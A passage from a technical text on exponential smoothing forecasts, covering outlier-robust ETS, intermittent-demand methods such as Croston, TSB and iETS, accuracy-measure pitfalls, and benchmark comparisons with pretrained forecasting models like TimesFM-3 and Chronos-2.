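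Forecasts that adapt quickly can also help measure the effect of a policy. In *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021) forecast UK unemployment with methods that adjust rapidly to breaks. Their forecasts soon reflected the effects of the job-protection measures introduced with the first lockdown. A forecast based on economic theory did not include those measures, so Castle, Doornik and Hendry interpreted the gap between the two as a measure of how far the furlough scheme had held unemployment down. This assumes that the theory-based forecast would otherwise have been accurate, even though the recession was unlike any in its data.

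### Smoothing another model's errors

Intercept correction adds a model's last error to its next forecast. Smoothing any model's errors with ETS and adding the result to its forecasts seems a natural extension. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Context of Errors*, tried this on five pretrained forecasting models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. These large neural networks forecast new series without further training. The tests used six standard datasets covering electricity transformers, exchange rates and weather, with horizons of 30, 96 and 336 periods.

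Their smoother was a form of Holt's method with preset parameters: 0.3 for the level, 0.03 for the trend and a damping factor of 0.98. It limited extreme errors and reduced the correction when recent errors were erratic. It still made the forecasts worse for every model on every collection, raising squared error by 126% on average and by 66% to 201% in individual cases.

The choice of parameters probably explains much of the size of this result. With a damping factor of 0.98, a forecast 96 periods ahead includes 42 times the estimated trend, so a slight chance drift in the errors becomes a large correction. The errors were also old, because the experiment withheld the outcome of each 96-period forecast until all 96 periods had passed. A smoother with fitted parameters and no trend might have done far less harm.

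An exponential smoother applied to the pretrained models' errors would still have had little to correct. Intercept correction helps a model that keeps forecasting from an old mean, because its errors then have the same sign for a long time. The pretrained models received the latest 520 observations for each forecast, so their input already included any recent change of level. If the errors have no such pattern, adding a smoothed average of them to the forecast only adds noise. With an alpha of 0.3, this raises the one-step squared error by 18%.

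A second experiment supports this explanation. Dai and colleagues trained a small linear model to correct the forecasts. Squared error rose by 0.7% on average when the linear model's only input was the past errors, but fell by 6.5% when its inputs were the recent data and the pretrained model's own forecast. Exponential smoothing contributed to that gain by averaging the size of past errors, which determined how much weight the corrected forecast received relative to the original. Without this weighting, the improvement shrank to 5.2%.

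## What noise, outliers and zeros do to ETS

The updates that help ETS adapt to a lasting change also respond to random variation, one-off promotions and data-entry errors, so its forecasts include effects that will not recur.

### Steady noise and single spikes

Steady noise does little harm when alpha is low, because positive and negative errors largely cancel. It raises the one-step squared error by only 11% when alpha is 0.2, according to the noise formula in the previous section.

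An outlier shifts later forecasts in its own direction, with no opposite shock to offset it. Suppose the level is 100, alpha is 0.2, and one observation is 150 before the series returns to 100. The error of 50 raises the level by 10, so the next forecast is 10 too high. The two after that are 8 and 6.4 too high, and the eleventh is still about 1 too high. These errors eventually add up to 50, the size of the spike, for any alpha. A higher alpha concentrates the same total in fewer periods. At 0.5, the first forecast is 25 too high and the fifth is only 1.6 too high.

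A trend component increases the spike's effect on long-horizon forecasts. With a beta of 0.02, the error of 50 also adds 1 unit per period to the trend, so an undamped forecast twelve periods ahead moves by 10 + 12 × 1 = 22. With a damping factor of 0.9, it moves by 16.5. A seasonal component makes the effect last longer. If the spike falls in December and gamma is 0.1, the December effect rises by 5, and the following December's forecast is about 6 too high, although the level has almost recovered by then.

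### How outliers distort the fit

An outlier also affects the parameters, because the software fits them to the whole history. Take a noise-free series with one spike of size $S$. The error on the spike itself is $S$ whatever alpha is. The errors after it are $\alpha S$, $\alpha(1-\alpha)S$ and so on, and their squares add up to

$$\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,S^2$$

In simple exponential smoothing, a single outlier of size $S$ causes errors in later forecasts. Their squares sum to a third of $S^2$ when alpha is 0.5 and about 5% of it when alpha is 0.1, so minimising squared errors pushes alpha down. A lasting jump in the level pushes alpha up.

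Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010), in *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing*, measured how outliers distort Holt's method on 1,000 simulated series with a slowly moving level and trend. When they replaced about 5% of the noise terms, which had a standard deviation of 1, with values around 20, the average fitted alpha fell from 0.36 to 0.14. A model with such a low alpha adjusts too slowly to real changes in the level.

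An outlier also raises the estimated error variance. One spike of 50 among 100 observations with a noise standard deviation of 5 doubles the average squared error, even if alpha is close to 0, so every prediction interval is about 40% wider than it should be in ordinary periods.

Outliers can change which model the software selects. A spike adds a large amount to every candidate's sum of squared errors, so an improvement in fit becomes a smaller share of the total. Suppose 60 months of data combine noise and a fixed monthly pattern, each with a standard deviation of 5, and the pattern is too irregular for a moving level to follow. A seasonal model removes about 60% of the squared error, more than the 44% that AICc requires at this length. With one spike of 50 in the middle of the series, the seasonal model removes only about 41%, and AICc selects a flat forecast.

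### Clipping the observations

Gelper and colleagues limit this damage by cleaning each observation before the smoothing equations use it. If the forecast error is larger than $k$ times the usual size of the errors, the method replaces the observation with the value at that limit:

$$y_t^* = \hat{y}_t + \max\left(-k\hat{\sigma}_t,\ \min\left(k\hat{\sigma}_t,\ y_t - \hat{y}_t\right)\right)$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}_t$ is an estimate of the error scale, similar to a standard deviation. The level, trend and season then follow the ordinary equations with $y_t^*$ in place of $y_t$. Gelper and colleagues set $k$ to 2.

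Crevits and Croux, in *Forecasting using Robust Exponential Smoothing with Damped Trend and Seasonal Components*, extended the method to the 15 models that ets() considers by default, and published it as the R package robets. They set $k$ to 3, so the rule clips a normally distributed error about once in 370 periods. (They put the rate of false alarms at 0.03%, but the correct figure is 0.27%.)

The scale estimate must resist outliers as well, because a single huge error could otherwise raise the limit so far that the next outlier passes through. In robets it changes slowly, and a bounded function $\rho$ caps the influence of any one error $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$:

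$$\hat{\sigma}_t^2 = \left[0.9 + 0.1\,\rho\!\left(\frac{e_t}{\hat{\sigma}_{t-1}}\right)\right]\hat{\sigma}_{t-1}^2, \qquad \rho(x) = \begin{cases} 4.12\left[1-(1-x^2/9)^3\right] & \text{if } |x| < 3 \\ 4.12 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For small errors $\rho$ is close to a multiple of $x^2$, so the recursion behaves like an ordinary running variance.

If the error scale is 5 before the same spike of 50, the error is ten times the scale, so $\rho$ is at its maximum of 4.12. The new squared scale is (0.9 + 0.412) × 25 = 32.8, which makes the scale 5.73 and the limit 3 × 5.73 = 17.2. The method treats the observation as 117.2 instead of 150. With an alpha of 0.2, the next forecast moves by 3.4 instead of 10. A spike of 500 would also move it by 3.4.

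Clipping needs reasonable forecasts from the beginning, so Crevits and Croux also protect the starting values from outliers. They use the repeated median to fit a line to the first five seasonal cycles, or to the first ten observations if the series is not seasonal. This method finds the median slope from each observation to all the others, then takes the median of those medians. For the values 10, 12, 14, 66 and 18, where the fourth should have been 16, ordinary least squares gives a slope of 7 and the repeated median gives 2. The starting seasonal effects are median rather than mean deviations from the line.

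To estimate the parameters, robets replaces the average squared error with

$$\tau^2 = \frac{s^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\rho\!\left(\frac{e_t}{s}\right)$$

where $s$ is a scale based on the median absolute error. If $s$ is 5, a spike of 50 adds 103 to the total before averaging, compared with 2,500 in an ordinary sum of squares. The outlier-robust AICc for additive models is $n\log\tau^2$ plus the usual penalty for the number of parameters, so a spike no longer swamps the differences between models.

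### Tests on simulated outliers

Gelper and colleagues compared several ways of protecting Holt's method from outliers on their simulated series. In some series the outliers were equally likely to be high or low, and in others they were all high. The table gives the one-step-ahead mean squared error, with no outliers in the forecast period.

| Method | No outliers | High and low | All high |
|---|---|---|---|
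| Standard Holt | 1.76 | 7.00 | 32.26 |
| Standard Holt after a two-standard-deviation rule | 1.84 | 2.43 | 10.34 |
| Clipping with an ordinary scale estimate | 1.83 | 2.65 | 16.96 |
| Clipping with an outlier-robust scale estimate | 1.86 | 2.10 | 2.21 |

The two-standard-deviation rule fits a straight line to the latest 20 or so observations and replaces any value too far from it. Outliers pull the line towards themselves and inflate the standard deviation, so the rule misses many of them. Outliers also inflate the ordinary scale estimate. After a spike of 50 with an error scale of 5, it would put the limit at 33, while the outlier-robust estimate with the same settings would put it at about 11. This protection raises squared error by roughly 6% when the data are clean.

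Crevits and Croux ran a broader simulation. For each of the 15 ETS models, they generated 500 series of 40 observations and added an outlier to each observation with 5% probability, or about two per series. The outliers had a standard deviation 20 times that of the noise. The table gives the one-step-ahead root mean squared error, multiplied by 100, for series generated from ETS(A,N,N). A perfect forecaster would score 5.

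| | Known model, clean | Known model, outliers | Selected model, clean | Selected model, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ETS | 5.00 | 8.50 | 5.18 | 12.55 |
| Outlier-robust ETS | 4.98 | 5.22 | 5.37 | 5.44 |

With automatic selection, outliers more than double the error of standard ETS, from 5.18 to 12.55, while the error of the outlier-robust version barely changes, from 5.37 to 5.44. When the software is given the right model, the error of standard ETS rises only to 8.50. On these series, choosing the wrong model therefore seems to cause more than half of the increase, although the standard errors of the two figures, 0.88 and 1.60, make the exact share uncertain. For the other 14 models, most or all of the increase occurs even when the software is given the right model. With outliers, the outlier-robust version is clearly more accurate for all 15 models.

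These outliers were easy to find because their standard deviation was 20 times that of the noise, which put almost nine in ten beyond the clipping limit. They were also designed to last only one period, so clipping them was always right.

### Tests on real series

Gelper and colleagues also tested the methods on a Canadian series of monthly telephone sales from 1966 to 1973. A price promotion caused a large spike in month 83 that spilled over into month 84, and they forecast the five months after that. The mean squared error was 2,423 for the standard method, 174 after the two-standard-deviation rule and 37 for the outlier-robust version. This is a single series, and clipping helps most when a spike falls just before the forecast origin, as it did here.

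M3 gave a different result. Crevits and Croux ran both versions on its 3,003 series and computed the symmetric percentage error for each horizon.

| Periods ahead | Mean, standard | Mean, outlier-robust | Median, standard | Median, outlier-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 17.0 | 21.5 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 18 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

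The standard version had the lower average error at nearly every horizon, but the medians were almost equal, so the choice hardly mattered on a typical series. A minority of series with large errors must account for the gap in the averages.

Lasting changes probably explain much of that minority. In the simulation, every unusual observation was a temporary disturbance. In business and economic data, many unusual observations are the start of a new level, and Gelper and colleagues warn that their method then loses accuracy because it treats the first few observations after the shift as outliers. The next table gives the size of each version's next forecast error after an event of 50 units, with an alpha of 0.2, a starting error scale of 5 and no noise.

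| Observations since the event began | Spike, standard | Spike, outlier-robust | Lasting jump, standard | Lasting jump, outlier-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 40.0 | 46.6 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 32.0 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 25.6 | 38.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 16.4 | 27.0 |

After a jump, the outlier-robust version eventually catches up, because each large error raises the scale and with it the clipping limit. The error is inside the limit by the sixth observation, but until then the robust forecasts are worse than the standard ones. Crevits and Croux did not sort the M3 series by the kind of change they contained, so their figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

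They advise checking each series and using the outlier-robust version only where there are outliers. This works for an unusual value in the middle of the history, because later observations show whether the series returned to its previous pattern. It does not work for the last observation, which has the most influence on the forecast. In M3 series 819, a quarterly series, the last observation before the forecast period appears to be an outlier, but nobody could have known that from the data available at the time. Standard ETS selected a model with neither trend nor seasonality, while the outlier-robust version selected one with both and produced much better forecasts.

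Outside knowledge helps more here than a statistical rule. A forecaster who knows that a strike or a lockdown distorted some months can treat those months as missing, give them less weight or add a variable for the event. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar investigate all three options in *Forecasting interrupted time series*.

Outlier-robust intervals can also be too narrow, because they describe ordinary periods. If one observation in 20 is an outlier, an interval that contains 95% of ordinary outcomes contains only about 91% of all outcomes.

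### Positive data close to zero

Sales, visitors and rainfall cannot be negative, but a normal distribution has no lower limit. This hardly matters when the level is far above zero. When the level is lower, the forecast interval can include negative values. If a product sells about 10 units a month, the standard deviation of the errors is 4 and alpha is 0.3, the 95% interval from ETS(A,N,N) runs from 2.2 to 17.8 one month ahead and from −1.1 to 21.1 twelve months ahead.

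Akram, Hyndman and Ord (2008), in *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data*, studied the effect of assuming normal errors for data that cannot be negative. Their data included weekly sales of more than 300 items of costume jewellery. Normal errors were adequate for fitting the models and forecasting one step ahead, but the prediction intervals became increasingly unreliable at longer horizons.

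Some ETS models fail more severely, with infinite forecast variance when the errors are normal. In models with an additive error and a multiplicative trend, the trend update divides by the level, which can come arbitrarily close to zero, and the variance is infinite from three periods ahead. In models with an additive error, a multiplicative season and no multiplicative trend, the variance is infinite from 14 months ahead in monthly data. By default, ets() leaves out all these combinations.

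Purely multiplicative models such as ETS(M,N,N) can stay positive if their errors come from a suitable distribution, but Akram and colleagues found that a typical path still shrinks towards zero. The level is multiplied by $1+\alpha\varepsilon$ every period. These factors average 1, but their logarithms average about $-\alpha^2\sigma^2/2$, so most paths eventually fall while a few very high ones keep the average level constant. In their simulation, with $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ both at 0.3, a typical path loses about 5% in twelve periods and nearly everything in 2,000. This makes little difference to a forecast for next year, but it can distort a long simulation.

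*Staying Positive* proposes giving multiplicative models log-normal, gamma or inverse Gaussian errors, which allow only positive values and therefore exclude exact zeros.

### Intermittent demand

Many products sell nothing in most periods. Planners call this intermittent demand, and it is common for spare parts. Zeros rule out the multiplicative models, which divide by the level, so ordinary software uses additive ones with normal errors instead.

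Suppose a part sells in 30% of months, and sales in those months have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. Average demand is 1.5 a month, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation gives a 95% interval from −3.5 to 6.5 and a 28% chance of negative demand. It also gives no probability to demand of exactly zero, which occurs in 70% of months. If the quantity sold is 1 plus a Poisson number with mean 4, demand exceeds the upper limit in 6.4% of months instead of 2.5%.

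Simple exponential smoothing has another problem with such data, which John Croston pointed out in 1972. Suppose a customer buys 5 units every fourth month, so average demand is 1.25 a month. With an alpha of 0.2, the forecast settles into a cycle, falling from 1.69 just after each sale to 0.87 just before the next one. Planners usually reorder after a sale, when the forecast is 35% too high.

Croston's method applies simple exponential smoothing separately to the quantities sold and the intervals between sales. It updates both only when a sale occurs, and the forecast is the smoothed quantity divided by the smoothed interval. *Time series of counts*, a textbook section, works through three years of monthly sales of a lubricant that sold in only 11 of the 36 months. With an alpha of 0.1, the smoothed quantity is 2.750 and the smoothed interval is 2.793 months, so the forecast is 0.985 units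 a month.

The division biases the forecast slightly upward. If the smoothed interval is equally likely to be 2 or 6 months when the true average is 4, the estimated sales rate is 1/2 or 1/6, which averages 0.33 instead of 0.25. Syntetos and Boylan correct for this by multiplying the forecast by $1-\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the smoothing parameter for the intervals. This lowers the lubricant forecast to 0.935. In their test on 3,000 real series, the corrected version was more accurate than Croston's.

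Croston's method updates only after a sale, so its forecast never changes once a product stops selling. The forecast for the lubricant would stay at 0.985. The TSB method (Teunter, Syntetos and Babai, 2011) smooths the probability of a sale instead of the interval and updates it every period. With a smoothing parameter of 0.1, its forecast falls by 10% in each month without a sale, reaching 28% of its original value after a year without sales. When a product sells in every period, both methods reduce to simple exponential smoothing.

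None of these methods gives a distribution of future demand. According to the *croston_model* documentation in the R package forecast, Croston's method is not a true statistical model because it does not describe how the data arise. Shenstone and Hyndman argued in 2005 that any model underlying it would have to allow negative demand.

Svetunkov and Boylan (2017), in *Multiplicative State-Space Models for Intermittent Time Series*, replied that this conclusion depends on an additive error. They built a model, iETS, in which the error multiplies the size of the demand:

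$$y_t = o_t z_t, \qquad z_t = \ell_{t-1}(1+\varepsilon_t), \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1}(1+\alpha\,\varepsilon_t)$$

The variable $o_t$ is 1 with probability $p_t$ and 0 otherwise, and $z_t$ is the quantity a customer would buy. The last two equations are ETS(M,N,N), with an error distribution that keeps $z_t$ positive. If $p_t$ is always 1, iETS is an ordinary ETS model.

A second smoothing model describes the probability $p_t$. Svetunkov's (2026) documentation for *oes()* lists five versions of this model. The probability can be fixed, it can follow a single ETS model for the odds of a sale, the odds against a sale or the probability itself, or it can follow a general form with two ETS models. The version based on the odds against a sale underlies Croston's method if the model works with the intervals between sales, and the version that models the probability itself corresponds to TSB.

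A planner can set stock levels directly from such a model. In the spare-part example, the chance of a sale in any month is 30%, so demand exceeds a given quantity in 5% of months if one sale in six exceeds it. Under the Poisson assumption, that quantity is 7 units. The model also separates uncertainty about when sales happen from uncertainty about their size. The variance of monthly demand is 6.45, and 5.25 of it would remain if every sale were exactly 5 units. Knowing when the next sale will come would therefore help much more than better forecasts of its size.

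The right quantity to forecast depends on the decision. *iETS* (2023) notes that decisions to stop selling a product often rely on its average demand, while restocking decisions depend on the upper part of the demand distribution.

*Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) tested that upper part on five collections totalling more than 40,000 series. Its baseline forecast is the quantiles of each product's own history. The table gives the pinball loss, divided by the loss of the historical quantiles on past data, for Walmart's daily sales from M5 and for monthly sales of car parts.

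| Quantile | M5, history | M5, iETS | Car parts, history | Car parts, iETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80th | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| 90th | 1.54 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| 95th | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| 99th | 1.24 | 1.39 | 1.79 | 2.92 |

iETS was better up to the 90th percentile but worse at the 99th, by 63% on car parts. A planner who wants to run out of a part in only 1% of months would have done better on these two collections with the part's own history. On vehicle sales with only 18 months of data, the result at the 99th percentile went the other way, with 3.1 for iETS and 4.16 for the history. So few observations can hardly show what happens once in a hundred months. TiDE, a small neural network trained on all the series of a collection together, was generally more accurate than the methods fitted to one series at a time, including iETS.

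### Why MASE rewards a forecast of zero

The choice of accuracy measure can determine which of these methods appears best. Absolute errors favour a forecast of zero for products that seldom sell, as the M5 organisers recognised, because the median minimises the average absolute error and is zero when most periods have no sales. Such a forecast is useless for deciding stock, since a shop that followed it would never have the product to sell. In the spare-part example, forecasting zero every month gives an average absolute error of 1.5, while forecasting the true mean of 1.5 gives 2.1. MASE divides both errors by the same number, so it is 29% lower for the forecast of zero. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated the same process and found that a forecast of zero had the lowest MASE at every series length.

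The root mean squared error is 2.5 for the mean forecast and 2.9 for the forecast of zero, so RMSSE, the M5 measure, reverses the ranking and puts the mean forecast first. For stock decisions, the pinball loss at the relevant quantile is more informative. At the 95th percentile, a forecast of zero has a loss of 1.43, more than four times the 0.33 for the correct value, 7.

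## How ETS compares with neural and pretrained forecasting models

ETS learns only from the series it forecasts, while the hybrid that won M4 also learned from the other series in the same collection. A pretrained forecasting model learns from millions of series and then forecasts new ones without further training. The best pretrained models are now much more accurate than ETS on the main benchmarks, where many series are recorded hourly or more often. On monthly series the gap is much smaller, and in some tests ETS matches or beats them.

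### How pretrained models forecast

The best-known pretrained models in late 2026 include TimesFM-3 from Google, Chronos-2 from Amazon, TiRex from NX-AI and Toto 2.0 from Datadog. They differ in detail but follow similar steps:

1. The software rescales the history, so that a series in millions looks like a series in tens.
2. It cuts the history into patches, often of 32 consecutive values, and a small network turns each patch into a list of numbers.
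3. The main network combines the patches. In most models it is a transformer, which learns how much weight each patch should give to the others. TiRex uses a recurrent network, which reads the patches in order.
4. A final layer returns several quantiles for each future period, and the software converts them back to the original units. The median serves as the point forecast.

In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) describe these designs alongside their own pretrained models, t0-alpha and t0-beta. Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the pinball loss, and they then stay fixed when the network forecasts a new series. TimesFM-3 has about 330 million parameters, Chronos-2 about 120 million and the largest Toto 2.0 about 2.5 billion. ETS(A,Ad,N) has six parameters, counting the starting states and the variance, and the software estimates them again for every series.

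In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model on a mixture of real and simulated series, some of them generated by random exponential smoothing processes. In *Timestral*, Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) relied more on simulated data. They pretrained their models, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, on simulated series alone and added real data only in a shorter second stage.

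Petralia and colleagues interpret such training as approximate Bayesian inference. The network is trained on series from many processes and learns to infer which of those processes could have produced a given history, and its forecast averages over them. AutoETS uses only the one series, and with two years of monthly data AICc selects a seasonal model only when the seasonal pattern is very strong. A network trained on many yearly cycles can detect one from much weaker evidence.

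### Standings on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

Developers of pretrained models usually report results on two public benchmarks. GIFT-Eval has 97 forecasting tasks from seven domains, with data recorded at intervals from seconds to years. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks, 46 of which include outside variables such as prices, weather or holidays.

Both benchmarks divide a method's error on each task by that of the seasonal naive forecast and take the geometric mean of the ratios. The fev-bench leaderboard shows one minus this mean as a percentage, but the table gives the mean itself for both benchmarks, so 1 matches the seasonal naive forecast and lower is better. GIFT-Eval scores distributional forecasts with CRPS, and fev-bench uses a scaled pinball loss. The figures come from Meyer and colleagues for the newest models, from Shchur and colleagues for the other fev-bench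 entries, and from Ansari and colleagues for the classical methods on GIFT-Eval.

| Method | GIFT-Eval, MASE | GIFT-Eval, distribution | fev-bench, MASE | fev-bench, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.667 | 0.456 | – | 0.513 |
| Toto 2.0, largest | 0.696 | 0.476 | – | 0.556 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.697 | 0.478 | – | 0.545 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.645 | 0.527 |
| TFT, a neural network trained on each task | – | – | 0.795 | 0.678 |
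| Median of four classical methods | – | – | 0.836 | 0.793 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.074 | – | 0.884 | 0.787 |
| AutoETS | 1.212 | 7.489 | 0.977 | 1.268 |
| Seasonal naive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pretrained models clearly beat ETS. ETS point forecasts are 21% less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast on GIFT-Eval and 2% more accurate on fev-bench, while the pretrained models cut the seasonal naive error by about a third. Petralia and colleagues report that the largest Timestral model now ranks first on both benchmarks, ahead of TimesFM-3, which had led them since Google Research announced it in *TimesFM-3* on 31 August 2026. The leading pretrained models have similar accuracy, so their order makes little difference to the comparison with ETS.

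Neural networks trained separately on each task also beat AutoETS on fev-bench, but they need far more computation. The median time for 100 series was 829 seconds for TFT, one of these networks, compared with 3.5 seconds for AutoETS and 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2, which ran on a graphics processor.

The type of data accounts for part of the gap. In fev-bench, 46 tasks are hourly or finer and only 17 are monthly, quarterly or yearly, the frequencies that make up 95% of M4. To save time, Shchur and colleagues limited the classical methods to the last 1,000 observations and to seasonal cycles of at most 200 periods. Five-minute data have a daily cycle of 288 periods, so AutoETS forecast them without modelling that cycle. On three tasks AutoETS ran for more than six hours, and they used the seasonal naive score instead. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes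 a similar rule for GIFT-Eval.

When Shchur and colleagues weighted the data frequencies equally, Chronos-2's lead over the median of four classical methods on the distribution score fell from 0.27 to 0.21. External variables do not explain the lead either. Using them lowered Chronos-2's ratio from 0.59 to 0.53 on the 42 tasks where they vary over time, but the original TiRex ignores them and still scored 0.574 over all the tasks.

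AutoETS does worst on distributional forecasts, with a CRPS 7.5 times that of the seasonal naive forecast on GIFT-Eval. Long horizons probably contribute. Forecasting five-minute data one day ahead takes 288 steps. With the smoothing parameters from the damped-trend example (an alpha of 0.3 and a beta of 0.05), the standard deviation of the forecast error at that horizon is 12 times the one-step value for a damped trend and 145 times for an undamped one. A few extremely wide intervals can then dominate an average over tasks. On fev-bench, which caps the ratio for any one task at 100, AutoETS scored 1.27.

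### Nine simulated processes

A public benchmark may include series that a pretrained model was trained on. Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating their own data. They generated 200 series for each combination of nine processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), or 7,200 in all. Each method forecast the next 12 periods. On the two seasonal processes, the classical methods received the cycle length, while the pretrained model, TimesFM-3, received only the observations. The classical methods ran in StatsForecast with its default settings.

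They fixed the processes, methods, error measures and five hypotheses in a written protocol on 8 September 2026, 22 minutes before the first forecast. They published the protocol only the next day, so the evidence for this timing comes from their own computer. None of the hypotheses held without qualification. They had expected classical methods to beat TimesFM-3 on series from the methods' own model family, most clearly with 24 observations, but at that length the result was the opposite.

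The table summarises each method's MASE relative to the best method's over the 36 combinations. The last column leaves out seasonal series with only two cycles of history.

| Method | Median ratio to the best | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without two-cycle series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Mean of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
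| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 combinations, AutoARIMA in 10 and AutoETS in 2. Ebrahim and colleagues defined the ratios only after fixing the protocol, so they treat the ratios as descriptions of the results, not as tests.

An overall ranking hides large differences between processes. Dividing AutoETS's average MASE by TimesFM-3's shows them, with values below 1 in favour of AutoETS.

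| Process | 24 observations | 48 | 96 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), which returns to a fixed mean | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| AR(1) plus a share of the last error | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| AR(1) with calm and volatile periods | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ETS(A,A,A) | 2.63 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, with a pattern that drifts | 2.73 | 1.33 | 2.14 | 0.93 |
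| Moving level with one large jump | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| S-shaped growth to a ceiling | 1.11 | 2.13 | 1.36 | 1.04 |
| Intermittent demand | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.35 |

AutoETS consistently loses on the three processes that return to a fixed mean, and the gap widens with a longer history because ETS does not model that return, however much data it has. On the plain AR(1) series, its MASE stayed at about 1.57 at every length, while AutoARIMA's fell from 1.49 to 1.27 and TimesFM-3's from 1.42 to 1.25 as the history grew.

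### Seasonal series, short and long

The study's most surprising result is in the ETS(A,A,A) row. With 24 months of history, AutoETS had a MASE of 3.03 on series generated by an ETS process, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. AutoETS chose a non-seasonal model for all 200 series, as the AICc penalty for a seasonal model would suggest, even though the simulated seasonal pattern initially moved about 10 units above and below the level and the noise had a standard deviation of only 2. R's ets() also chose non-seasonal models for all of them and scored 3.30.

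At 48 months, AutoETS chose a seasonal model every time, and its MASE fell to 0.74, against 0.82 for TimesFM-3. The two were level at 96 and 200 months. R's ets() did better on the same series, scoring 0.72 at 96 months and 0.64 at 200, against 0.76 and 0.69 for TimesFM-3. So when the data came from an ETS process and covered four years or more, a well-fitted ETS model was about 6 to 9% more accurate than TimesFM-3.

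The choice of ETS software mattered more on the seasonal ARIMA series. At 96 months, R's ets() had an error of 1.04, slightly better than TimesFM-3's 1.12, while StatsForecast's AutoETS did much worse at 2.41. At 48 months, both ETS packages had errors above 1.7, against 1.30 for TimesFM-3 and 1.02 for the seasonal naive forecast. AutoARIMA, which could represent the process exactly, beat TimesFM-3 by more than 20% at every length of 48 months or more.

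Much of the classical methods' poor worst case comes from comparing them with a seasonal naive forecast that is given the length of the cycle. Ebrahim and colleagues reran the simulation with randomly drawn parameters and made the classical methods test for seasonality. The test needs at least three cycles, so with 24 months of data the seasonal naive forecast became an ordinary naive forecast, and its MASE on the seasonal ARIMA series rose from 1.09 to 4.26. AutoARIMA's worst ratio improved to 1.58, close to TimesFM-3's 1.55, although AutoARIMA's own forecasts at 24 months had not improved. Forecasters usually know whether their data are monthly, so the version with a known cycle is closer to ordinary practice.

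### Breaks, ceilings, outliers and zeros

Both of AutoETS's wins came on the process with a moving level and one jump, which was ten times the standard deviation of the noise and occurred 70% of the way through the history. AutoETS and TimesFM-3 stayed within about 5% of each other at every length.

Their prediction intervals differed much more. Averaged over the four lengths, AutoETS's 80% intervals contained 99% of outcomes and TimesFM-3's contained 86%. The interval score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for outcomes outside it, was 7.2 for AutoETS and 4.6 for TimesFM-3. The old jump inflates the variance that ETS estimates. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide as those of the classical methods.

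On S-shaped growth, the results depended on how much of the curve the history covered. With 48 observations, growth had been slowing for only 12 periods at the forecast origin, and AutoETS scored 1.60 against 0.75 for TimesFM-3. With 200 observations, the curve had already flattened, and both models scored between 0.93 and 0.97. This fits the earlier argument that the history provides little evidence for damping an ETS trend until growth has clearly slowed.

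Outliers slightly improved TimesFM-3's results relative to the classical methods. In a version of the rerun, each past observation had a 3% chance of shifting by four to six standard deviations, while the outcomes had no outliers added. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than a classical method in 101 of 180 comparisons and worse in 27, compared with 93 and 29 without outliers. Ebrahim and colleagues ran standard ETS but not its outlier-robust version.

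For intermittent demand, the 35% gap in MASE arises mostly because a median forecast close to zero scores well on that metric. AutoETS had a lower RMSSE than TimesFM-3's median at every length, but the average of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles did about as well as AutoETS or better. TimesFM-3 was clearly better at forecasting the whole distribution, with a pinball loss 15 to 19% lower than AutoETS's. Svetunkov and Boylan's iETS, which doesn't assume normal errors as AutoETS does, had a lower pinball loss than TimesFM-3 at every length. Using the quantiles of the past data did about as well as iETS. Demand in this process was independent from one period to the next, which favours simple summaries of the past, so the result may not hold for products whose demand changes over time.

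### Long horizons and simple patterns that pretrained models miss

Ebrahim and colleagues also regenerated the processes with a horizon of 48 periods. The table shows each method's worst ratio to the best method, excluding the S-shaped process.

| Method | Periods 1–12 | Periods 13–24 | Periods 25–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 3.33 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.41 |
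| AutoETS | 3.49 | 2.17 | 1.67 |

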